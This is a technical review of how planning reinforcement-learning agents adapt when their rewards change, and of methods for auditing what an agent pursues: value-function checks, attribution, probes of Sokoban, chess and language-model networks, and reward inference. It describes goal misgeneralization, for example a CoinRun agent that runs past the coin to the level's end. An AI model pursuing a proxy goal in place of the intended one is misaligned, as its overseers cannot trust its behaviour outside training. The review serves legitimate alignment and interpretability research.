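The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* also uses stored action values for branches that a search has not expanded. Habits may also guide the search itself. *How Habit Learning Guides Planning* found that people planning a route through a maze used learned habits in a way that closely fitted a model in which habits determine which futures are considered, much as MuZero's policy prior does. But people don't always need stored values. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*,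 participants adjusted how far ahead they planned on maps they had never seen, which left them little opportunity to store any.

### The LoCA test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a revaluation test for artificial agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and no other rewards. The experiment has three phases:

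1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains until it has nothing more to learn, and from almost everywhere it heads for T1.
2. T1 now pays only 1. The agent trains in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it can learn about the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains in the whole environment. At regular intervals, the researchers place it near the middle and check whether it goes to T2.

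The *LoCA regret* adds up the training steps in the third phase, weighted by how often the agent still fails the check. An agent that fails every check for 1,000 steps and then passes every later one has a regret of 1,000. An agent that adjusted its behavior throughout the environment during the second phase has a regret of zero.

Van Seijen and colleagues first ran the test on a grid of 25 by 4 squares, with simple learners that store a separate number for every state. The table gives their regret in thousands of steps, and compares it with the regret of the same learners when they start on the new task with no earlier training:

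| Learner | No earlier training | After the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, full planning at every step | 7.29 | 0 |
| Same model, one value update per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa(λ), no model | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning, no model | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The full planner recalculates the value of every state whenever its model changes, so it had adapted before the third phase began. It still had zero regret when the researchers made it learn its model ten times more slowly. The learner in the second row had learned just as much about the new reward, but it updated the value of only the state it was in, so its values outside the zone still reflected the old reward of 4 when the third phase began. The difference between 0 and 1.72 therefore comes from out-of-date values, not ignorance of the new reward.

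In a further experiment, Van Seijen and colleagues showed that a world model can also preserve an old goal. They compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead from a single action. A five-step prediction depends on the four actions that follow the first, and these models' predictions reflected the behaviour seen in training, which was to head for T1. On the new task alone, the five-step model learned fastest, with a regret of 34.5 against 43.0 for the one-step model. After the local change, its regret was 34.8, while that of the one-step model was only 1.7. Inspecting only the reward table and the value function would have missed this source of the old behaviour.

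### MuZero on the LoCA test

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, where the cart had to come nearly to rest. MuZero's regret was 2,240 steps in its best setting and ranged from 2,460 to 6,120 in the other reported settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which has no model. MuZero therefore adapted faster than Sarsa(λ), but it did not adapt as an ideal planner would, even on this simple task.

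The horizon could explain much of this. The cart needs about 80 to 120 steps to get from the middle to either end state, but with 50 simulations per decision, MuZero could search at most 50 steps ahead. Its choice from the middle therefore depended on value estimates at the end of the search, which still reflected the old reward. Doubling the simulations made little difference, but a tree of 100 states is still too shallow if it branches at all.

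The policy prior may also have slowed MuZero down. The agent adds random noise to the prior at the top of the tree, which makes the search try actions that the old policy would have neglected. Doubling the noise from its lowest level reduced the regret from 5.93 to 2.24. Adding more noise than that increased the regret again, and at very high levels MuZero never learned the right policy. Van Seijen and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

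### Stuck between the old reward and the new one

A hybrid agent may fail to adapt even after it learns about a nearby change, because the tail values for the alternatives may also be out of date. For example, suppose a corridor has T1 at its left end and T2 at its right, and the discount is 0.97, as in the grid experiment. The agent stands just outside the zone, three steps from T1 and 22 from T2. It has learned that T1 now gives a reward of 1 and has corrected its values inside the zone, but not outside it.

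With a horizon of five, walking to T1 scores 1 × 0.97² = 0.94. Waiting outside the zone scores 3.23, which is the old value of the agent's present square (4 × 0.97² = 3.76) discounted over five steps. Walking five steps towards T2 scores 2.78, because the old values there are also based on returning to T1 for a reward of 4. The agent therefore stays where it is and earns nothing, although it could collect 2 at T2, worth 1.05 after discounting.

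A somewhat longer lookahead doesn't help. At a horizon of 22, the agent can foresee the reward at T2, but waiting still scores higher, at 1.93. Walking to T2 scores more than waiting only when the agent looks at least 42 steps ahead. The prediction that an agent adapts at once to a change within its horizon holds only if none of the plans it compares end in states whose values depend on the old reward.

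Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, observed this kind of behaviour. They compared three learners that store a number for each state and perform equally well on the original task. All three choose actions by a short lookahead with a learned model and a stored value at the end. They differ in how they predict and in which values they update:

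- A learner with a one-step model that updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step adapted fully, although it trained only in the zone.
- A learner with the same model that updated only its current state failed to adapt.
- A learner with a two-step model failed as well, even though it updated random states.

The two learners that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Sarsa(λ), which has no model, scored higher than either because it kept going to T1 for the reward of 1. A higher score after the change therefore does not always mean better adaptation.

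An agent can pass this test without choosing its actions by looking ahead to the changed reward. The learner that passed looks only one step ahead, so its choices depend heavily on its value function. It passed because simulated experience corrected that function everywhere, including for places it had not revisited. A pass therefore shows only that every component that influenced the choice reflected the changed reward.

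Wan and colleagues suspect that MuZero has trouble partly for the same reason as the learner that updated only its current state, since MuZero trains its value function on states it has visited. They also argue that the size of the LoCA regret is hard to interpret, because once the agent trains in the whole environment again, how fast it adapts depends on exploration and on how well it represents states, as well as on planning. Their version of the test checks only whether the agent can come close to the best possible return while its training is confined to the zone.

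### When the reward model is out of date

Wan and colleagues gave this stricter test to two agents that learn from images. PlaNet searches its learned model when it acts, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience simulated by its model. Each agent had to move the tip of a two-bar arm to one of two targets. Both did well on the original task but failed to adapt to the change.

PlaNet has no value function to go out of date, so a failed revaluation test doesn't by itself show that the critic is at fault. The researchers found the problem by checking the reward that DreamerV2's model predicted at each position of the arm. DreamerV2 trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. When the buffer kept everything, old records of T1 outnumbered the new ones and the model kept overestimating T1's reward. When the researchers cleared the buffer at the change, the model learned the correct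 reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks often lose old knowledge this way, called catastrophic forgetting, when they train only on new data.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) published a solution a year later in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. Their buffer deletes the oldest records near each new one, whereas an ordinary buffer, when full, deletes its oldest records overall. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1 without removing records from elsewhere. A separate network learns which states are near each other, based on how few actions it takes to get from one to the other.

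With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted and came close to the best possible return. The readings from DreamerV2's reward model show why:

| Replay buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (true value 1) | Rest of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Large, deletes the oldest records | About 2.5 | Remembered |
| Small, deletes the oldest records | About 1 | Forgotten, including T2 |
| Deletes old records near new ones | About 1 | Remembered |

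The model still predicted a reward of 2.5 for T1, more than the 2 that T2 gives, so an agent that planned perfectly with this model would also have chosen T1. Changing the buffer did not change the planning method, which is strong evidence that DreamerV2's old goal had survived in its reward model and the data used to train it. The targets were only about 25 actions away on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that planning itself may need to change for more distant targets.

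### Newer agents

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2019 and 2020, so these results show how particular designs failed and don't establish limits on current agents. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still draws the general lesson that learning a model and searching with it does not guarantee that an agent will revise what is outdated while keeping what is still valid. It also calls LoCA a narrow test because only one local reward changes.

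Recent work on adaptation mostly measures how agents adjust to changes in dynamics, not changes in reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) used DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to control a model car. The agent needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to the real one and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car handled. The study leaves changes in reward to future work.

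*Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) did include changes in reward. Its method, CLAW, trains one network to produce small corrections to a world model from a few seconds of new experience. CLAW adapted better than further gradient training or giving the model recent experience as context. But the new environment has to come from a family that the designers know in advance, and an agent in the LoCA test gets no such preparation. Quickly correcting the reward model would also not be enough for an agent with a learned tail value, as the corridor example shows.

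### A policy and a critic with different goals

Researchers can also look for an agent's goal by comparing what its components respond to. Langosco and colleagues, whose agent collected more keys than it could use, did this in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

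They then examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the policy had favored the states the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped there or come back, but it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

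Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Neither had learned to pursue the coin, although the reward was correct throughout. The critic's estimates forecast reward well in training, where the coin was always at the end of the level. The space beyond the wall was new to both networks, so the lower estimates there might reflect unfamiliarity more than any preference for the wall. Either way, using the critic to predict what this agent would do beyond the wall would have given the wrong answer every time.

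The CoinRun agent had no planner. Its critic helped train the policy but had no influence on the agent's actions afterwards, so the policy unsurprisingly determined its behaviour. A planner that used this critic with a correct reward model would presumably collect a coin within its horizon, and otherwise head for the wall and stop there. That would be a third pattern of behaviour from the same training, but nobody has run this experiment on the CoinRun agent.

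More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments in three sets of mazes. In one set, a mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another set, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and moving it off the dish in about 1% of the training mazes was enough to stop the mouse from pursuing the dish instead.

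They also tested training methods that look for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and train on those more often. In the corner mazes, all of these methods produced the intended behaviour at 1%. The agents again had no planner, and the researchers studied only the agents' behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy, the critic or both had learned the wrong goal.

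### What MuZero's search is for

MuZero has both a policy network and a planner, so researchers can switch its search on or off at different points. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this on eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full MuZero:

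| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets for the policy | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

An agent that trained with search and then acted from its policy network alone kept 90% of the full score. Search after training usually added little, though it mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. For most of these tasks, the policy network already contained most of what the search had computed.

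When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search that trained the policy to a tree two steps deep, the resulting policy did about as well in most tasks as one trained with deeper search, and reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go. With such a shallow tree, nearly everything the policy learns about the distant future has to come from the value function. This suggests that errors in the value function could carry over into the policy, although the experiment did not trace any particular error.

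These results come from testing agents on the tasks they had trained on. Hamrick and colleagues moved agents trained on a few mazes of a Pac-Man-like game to new kinds of maze. There, search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations and then worsened it. Search with an exact simulator helped more, but performance still levelled off far below that of an agent trained on the new mazes, and eventually declined with more search. The researchers attribute that decline to errors in the value function and the policy prior, since the simulator is exact.

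### MuZero without its policy prior

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator. In Sokoban, the agent has five actions, so a search with five simulations tries each action once and takes the one with the best score. This one-step lookahead, with a perfect model and a learned estimate of the value after that step, did far worse than the policy network alone.

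MuZero's value function, like TD-MPC2's, is probably unreliable for actions that are rare in its training data, and a search that tries every action finds the overrated ones. In normal use, the policy prior keeps the search away from these actions. An examination of the value function across all states would therefore find many high estimates that the complete agent never acts on.

The learned world model has a similar weakness. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. Predictions were nearly exact over short sequences and got worse over longer ones, even for the agent's own policy. They were also worse for sequences the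 agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later, so more search with an early model would not have revealed that those policies were good.

He and colleagues then tested how well the models supported planning. To measure the model's contribution, they replaced the learned tail value with random rollouts in the model. They ran this search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action equal probability. With the uniform prior, the search partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, it outperformed the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

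Model errors probably explain much of the failure in Lunar Lander, where removing the prior did less harm to a search with the exact model. In Breakout, removing it did at least as much harm with the exact model, so the task may be too hard for an unguided search with random rollouts. In Cart Pole, the search kept to familiar actions and its predictions were more accurate when the prior guided it, which supports the idea that the prior protects the search from a faulty model.

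Hamrick and colleagues kept the learned values and supplied a perfect model, while He and colleagues kept the learned model and dropped the values. Both searches failed without the policy prior. So neither the value function nor the world model in MuZero works on its own as a description of what to aim for, because each is reliable only near the behaviour that the policy already produces.

### Telling a lost skill from a changed goal

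Both MuZero studies measured scores, which can fall either because the agent can no longer do anything useful or because it is skillfully pursuing something else. A Sokoban agent's failure without its policy prior shows that the prior is necessary for solving puzzles, but not that it holds the goal. To show that a component holds a goal, an experimenter has to change that component and see the agent competently pursue a different goal. The LoCA experiments come closest to this because they include a second destination, T2, and record whether the agent goes there.

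Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the probability that an agent is pursuing a goal. Their method compares two explanations of the agent's recorded path, one in which it is trying to maximise some reward and one in which it follows a fixed rule with no goal. They tried it on a small grid where an agent had learned to reach a goal square that was always in the same place. When they moved the goal and the agent went skilfully to the old location, the estimated probability was 0.9999. When they moved the starting point and the agent got stuck, it was 0.07.

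On the grid, the researchers could list every square that might be the goal. In larger environments, the method needs a list of plausible rewards and a way to calculate how an agent would pursue each one, which Langosco and colleagues say quickly becomes intractable. The method also identifies a goal from behaviour alone. To show whether the goal came from the reward model, the value function or the policy prior, researchers would have to combine the method with a change to one of those components.

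## Whether to audit the planner or the value function

An *audit* is an inspection meant to reveal what an agent pursues before its behaviour does. When an agent uses short lookahead, an auditor can examine its planner or its value function. There is a good argument for each, but neither argument holds for every agent.

### The case for the value function

The argument rests on three premises, and each has exceptions.

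- *The value function decides between plans.* It is the planner's only source of information about anything beyond the horizon. When the lookahead is short, it can supply most of the plan score. But the rewards inside the lookahead decide between plans that end in equally valued states.
- *The agent pursues whatever the value function rates highly.* A policy prior can prevent this by keeping the search away from highly rated states, as MuZero's appears to do.
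- *Values that look right on a sample of states are right where the planner uses them.* KataGo's estimates were good enough for superhuman play but badly wrong about the ring attack. A planner also favours high scores, so the end states of its chosen plans are not a random sample.

### The case for the planner

The argument for the planner also has three premises.

- *The planner's options and its choice are on record.* An auditor can list the plans that a robot controller or MuZero considered, with their scores. The list includes rejected plans, which the agent's behaviour never shows. This premise holds for any agent with a separate planner.
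- *The chosen plan shows what the agent wants.* Suppose an agent with a five-step horizon plans to fetch a key. The plan looks the same whether the agent wants the gold in a chest twenty steps away or just wants keys. The agent also replans after each action, so it may never carry out the rest of the plan.
- *The auditor can understand the simulated states.* In chess, each one is a position that anyone can set up on a board. But Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require MuZero's hidden states to resemble real positions.

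### Comparing pairs of states

A simple way to test a value function is to compare its estimates for two states that differ in one feature. To find out why an agent fetches keys, an auditor could measure how much holding a key adds to the estimated value of a maze with a locked chest, then repeat the measurement with the chest removed. If the agent's goal is gold, the key should add value only when the chest is there. If its goal is keys, the key should add about the same value in both mazes.

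Langosco and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked whether a coin affected their CoinRun critic's estimates, but they didn't run the equivalent test with keys on their key-collecting agent.

The method has two weaknesses. An edited state may be unlike anything in training, so a low value may reflect unfamiliarity. Amounts can also be shifted between reward and value without changing any decision, so the auditor has to include the agent's reward model in the comparison.

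### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows which parts of an image raised or lowered a network's output. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made such maps for the value function of an agent trained on CoinRun, applying a method called integrated gradients to one hidden layer of the network. The method raises all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual levels and records how much each one contributes to the change in value along the way. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the value for the actual image and the value when the layer's activations are all zero.

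The maps usually marked coins as raising the estimated chance of success, and enemies and buzzsaws as lowering it. The maps also showed why some estimates were wrong. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the agent itself as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

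To check the maps, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies barely changed. But the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were made invisible, so the network had other ways to detect them that the maps had missed.

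The edited layer feeds both the value function and the policy. The edit shows that the feature guides the agent's actions, but not that it does so through the value function, which this kind of agent doesn't use after training.

A map can also mislead when two features always occur together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value that should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or 3% for the coin and -1% for the wall. The two maps would look different, but the values would be the same in every ordinary level, so finding out whether an agent would still value the coin elsewhere requires moving it.

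Attribution worked worst on the agents that generalised worst. For an agent trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged 4% to 53% of its features interpretable, and the agent completed fewer than two thirds of new levels. For an agent trained on 100,000 levels, they judged 70% to 96% interpretable, and the agent completed 99% of new ones. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call these results illustrative.

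Learned reward models are no easier to inspect. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied similar methods to them and found that the models often rely on incidental features of the environment. The methods also tended to highlight irrelevant changes in the reward.

### Working back from values to a reward

An auditor can also calculate what reward a value function implies. If V is correct for the agent's policy and an action leads with certainty from s to s′, the Bellman equation gives

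r = V(s) − γV(s′)

In the fork example, where V overrates the room at 9.5 and γ is 0.9, this formula gives 10 for the last step along the corridor and 0 for every earlier step. For staying in the room, it gives 9.5 − 0.9 × 9.5 = 0.95 per step, but the agent's reward model gives 0, so the auditor has found the error.

The formula applies only to the action taken under the policy that V is based on. Under V, staying in the room is worth more than leaving, so the formula doesn't give the correct reward for leaving. It gives 9.5 − 0.9 × 5.90 = 4.19, but no reward has that value. If V is the optimal value function, the formula gives an upper limit on the reward of any other action.

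*Action values* remove this restriction. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, so the implied reward of any action is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · expected V(s′)

*IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, for a fixed policy, this kind of calculation matches each Q with exactly one reward function. It uses a "soft" version of the Bellman equation, in which V also includes a bonus for choosing actions randomly, as *SPRINQL* (2024) explains.

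The ambiguity between reward and value remains. Each Q-function implies one reward, but subtracting a number from all the action values in a state changes the implied reward without changing the agent's choice. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) therefore fixes this offset before calculating rewards, using the fact that terminal states have a value of zero.

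An auditor who has only a record of actions can't recover the reward without a further assumption about how the agent chooses. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) gives an exact formula for the reward when the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its true optimal value. An agent with a faulty critic or a strong policy prior does not choose this way.

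Small errors in V can cause large errors in the implied reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so every state is worth 100. If V is 1% too high in one state and 1% too low in the next, the implied reward is 2.99 instead of 1. Adding up the discounted implied rewards along a path cancels the errors at all states between the first and last, but the auditor can't tell which step the reward came from. Researchers developed these methods to learn from demonstrations, so using them to audit a planner's critic is an extrapolation.

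### Reading the search

An auditor of MuZero can see how often its search visited each action and each action's average score, but the states along a search path are harder to interpret. He et al. suspect that MuZero's learned model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies. If so, a path through its hidden states may not be a forecast of events.

If a simulator exists, the auditor can run the planned actions in it and look at the states they lead to. Another option is to train the world model to reconstruct what the agent observes. When Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate and the agent's behaviour did not change in any important way. It may therefore be possible to make a planner's states readable without much effect on the agent's behaviour, although a reconstruction may leave out information in the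 hidden state that affects its value.

### Planning inside a Sokoban network

Some networks learn to plan without a separate planner or world model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied one that plays Sokoban. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

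The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and drop routes that turned out to be blocked. Changing the activations that represented the plan changed where the agent went.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a plan in a similar network without probes. They identified 59 channels that hold the planned paths. Each channel is a grid of activations matching the board. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When they edited the channels for box and agent movements, the agent took the alternative action they had chosen 88.1% of the time.

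These channels also act as a value function. Targets send positive activation along a path, obstacles send negative activation, and the path with the stronger activation suppresses its rivals. The activations don't reflect a path's length, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. The agent prefers short paths because they finish connecting first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

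The preference for short paths therefore comes from how the network builds its plans, so an auditor who looked only for stored values would miss it. The network also has an ordinary critic, which Taufeeque and colleagues think probably works by counting the active squares in the plan. If they are right, this agent computes its value estimate from its plan, not the other way round.

### Planning inside a chess network

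Leela Chess Zero is an AlphaZero-style chess engine. Its network has separate policy and value outputs and plays strongly even without search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that information about moves up to seven ahead affects the network's choice of the next move, though the effect weakens with distance and depends heavily on the type of position. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one promising line of play, the network often switched to another.

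An auditor cannot predict what the network will play from finding this lookahead alone. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the network would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the right move but the final output did not. The lookahead in these puzzles worked much as it did in puzzles the network solved. In 97.0% of these 8,648 puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose.

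The late layers favoured safe moves, while most of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The fault therefore lay mostly in the policy's bias toward safe moves. Auditors would have missed this bias if they had checked only the value output, or if they had stopped after finding the lookahead.

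Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar diagnosis using a different method. They approximated the computation in Leela's layers with components that are easier to interpret. In their detailed case study of a single position, the network gave a move that delivered immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the checkmating move's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to defence around one pawn.

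### Language models with values they do not use

Language models also contain value information that does not determine their actions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on a small grid with hidden obstacles and on a simulated shopping site. They trained probes to estimate the relative value of the available actions from each model's activations.

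| | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34% to 58% of decisions | Under 2% |
| Shopping | 40% to 44% | 8% to 13% |

A probe trained on correct answers might compute the best action from raw facts in the activations, even if the model never did. Luo and colleagues point out that their grid probe also succeeded where the agent had to take a detour, so it was not just measuring distance to the goal.

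Pushing activations along the probe's learned direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. Luo and colleagues then learned a second direction from how activations differ when the values of actions differ, and pushing along it worked more reliably. Combined with the probe, it raised one model's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452. So the directions that best reveal a value may not be the ones that control behaviour.

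*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found a similar problem in networks trained to predict the next move of a game. The part of the representation that revealed the board position was almost independent of the part that chose the move. An auditor also can't assume that there is a plan to find. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes on ordinary text predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

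### Inferring a language model's reward from its outputs

When a language model has no separate critic, an auditor can try to infer its reward from what it writes. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compared a model with a version of it that had been through training to avoid toxic language. Both versions completed the same prompts. The method assumes that the reward of a completion is a weighted sum of features taken from a fixed network, and that the trained version's completion o⁺ beats the original's completion o⁻ with probability

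σ(α [R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α sets how decisive the comparison is.

Many sets of weights fit the same completions, so Bou and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over the weights and update it with new data in five rounds. The width of the distribution measures how much ambiguity remains.

Accuracy alone did not reveal this ambiguity. For a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy at picking the trained version's completion was 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five, but the distribution was far narrower after five. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward inferred in the first round, it avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". When they used rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward.

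The remaining uncertainty in the inferred reward also helped identify completions affected by irrelevant keywords that the researchers had added to some prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a standard toxicity score.

A narrow distribution rules out other weights on the chosen features, but it does not rule out rewards that combine those features in other ways or depend on different ones. The method also assumes that the trained version tends to prefer higher reward, which excludes the possibility that the model has the opposite reward and tends to prefer less of it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs a normative assumption of this kind. Because the method treats each completion as a single step, with no later steps, it cannot separate reward from value. It therefore cannot show whether a model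 that plans over many steps pursues something for its own sake or as a means.

### Comparing the planner's end states with long rollouts

An auditor can examine both components together by checking the value function only where the planner uses it. The test has three steps:

1. Run the planner from many starting states and save the end states of its best plans.
2. Continue from each end state for a long time in the real environment or an accurate simulator, and add up the discounted rewards.
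3. Check whether the value function ranks the end states in the same order as these returns do.

At the fork, an agent with a horizon of four compares the room, which V rates at 9.5, with the fourth state of the corridor, which V correctly rates at 9.0. A rollout from that corridor state returns 9.0. From the room, the best possible continuation returns 5.31, and the agent's own continuation returns 0 because the agent stays there. Both room returns are below 9.0, which reverses V's ranking, so the test finds the error with either continuation.

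Whether an audit reveals a wrong ranking depends on the starting state. With a horizon of five, a planner starting at the fork can reach the corridor's end state, worth 10, so the audit reveals none. Starting in the room does reveal one, because the planner uses one step to return to the fork and has only four left, which take it as far as the corridor state worth 9.0.

Testing with long rollouts takes many steps. With γ at 0.99 and constant reward, a rollout needs 459 steps to cover 99% of the total discounted reward. If returns vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5, it takes about 800 rollouts from each of two states to detect a difference of 0.5 in their average returns. The test is also impractical where actions are irreversible and no good simulator exists.

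The test follows from the plan score, but researchers have tried only parts of it. In their comparisons, Younger and, separately, Lin, Wang and colleagues measured average overestimates but not whether the value function ranked competing end states correctly.

### Varying the horizon

If the values, the world model and the search are all exact, the agent chooses an optimal action at every horizon. This follows from the Bellman equation. If the agent's choice changes with the horizon and the two actions are not tied for best, at least one of the three is inexact.

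At the fork, the agent enters the room when its horizon is four or less and takes the corridor when it is five or more. If the auditor knows the corridor scores 5.90, this switch also shows roughly how much the agent values the room. Entering at a horizon of four means V(room) × 0.9⁴ is more than 5.90, so V(room) is above 9.0. Taking the corridor at a horizon of five means V(room) is below 10.

An agent can make the same choice at every horizon tested and still be unsound. At the fork, an auditor who tried only horizons one to four would see the same wrong choice each time. If the choice does change with the horizon, the auditor still can't tell which component is at fault, because a longer lookahead also relies more on the world model. Repeating the test with an exact simulator would rule out model error.

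Varying the search budget, as researchers did with KataGo, is a related test. But extra simulations in a tree search add both depth and breadth, so a change in behaviour cannot be attributed to the horizon alone.

### Swapping one component

An auditor can also replace one component at a time. If the auditor corrects the room's value from 9.5 to 5.31, the agent at the fork takes the corridor at every horizon. Replacing the planner with another that also checks every plan could change only how the agent breaks ties, so the fault is in the value function.

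Sandmann and colleagues tried this kind of swap on Leela's full engine, which searches a tree as AlphaZero does. They kept the value output and replaced the policy prior with the one they read from the second-to-last layer. The table shows how often the engine played the right move. The "overridden" puzzles are those where the final output had dropped a correct move.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
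|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden puzzles, normal prior | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Overridden puzzles, earlier-layer prior | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Other puzzles, normal prior | 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Other puzzles, earlier-layer prior | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Changing the prior makes a large difference when the engine searches one position, because it then plays the move the prior ranks highest, but almost no difference when it searches 2,048. For most of these puzzles, the value output had favoured the right move all along, and more search let it outweigh the prior. The researchers chose the puzzles because the prior fails on them, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary games.

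A swap can also fail because the remaining parts do not work together, as happened when researchers removed MuZero's prior. The chess swap is more informative because the engine still played well with the replacement.

### When each audit tells more

| Agent | Where to look first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, wide search | Value function, at the planner's end states | Derived from the plan score; the chess swap supports the part about search |
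| Narrow search, strong prior | Policy prior and the plans it lets through | Tested in chess, and in MuZero, whose policy kept 90% of its score without search |
| Long horizon, accurate model, wide search | Reward model and planner | Derived |
| Long horizon, inaccurate model | World model, by running the plans for real | Derived; Agrawal and colleagues' maze planner is a tested example |
| Planning inside one network | Activations, with interventions to check what they control | Tested in Sokoban and chess |

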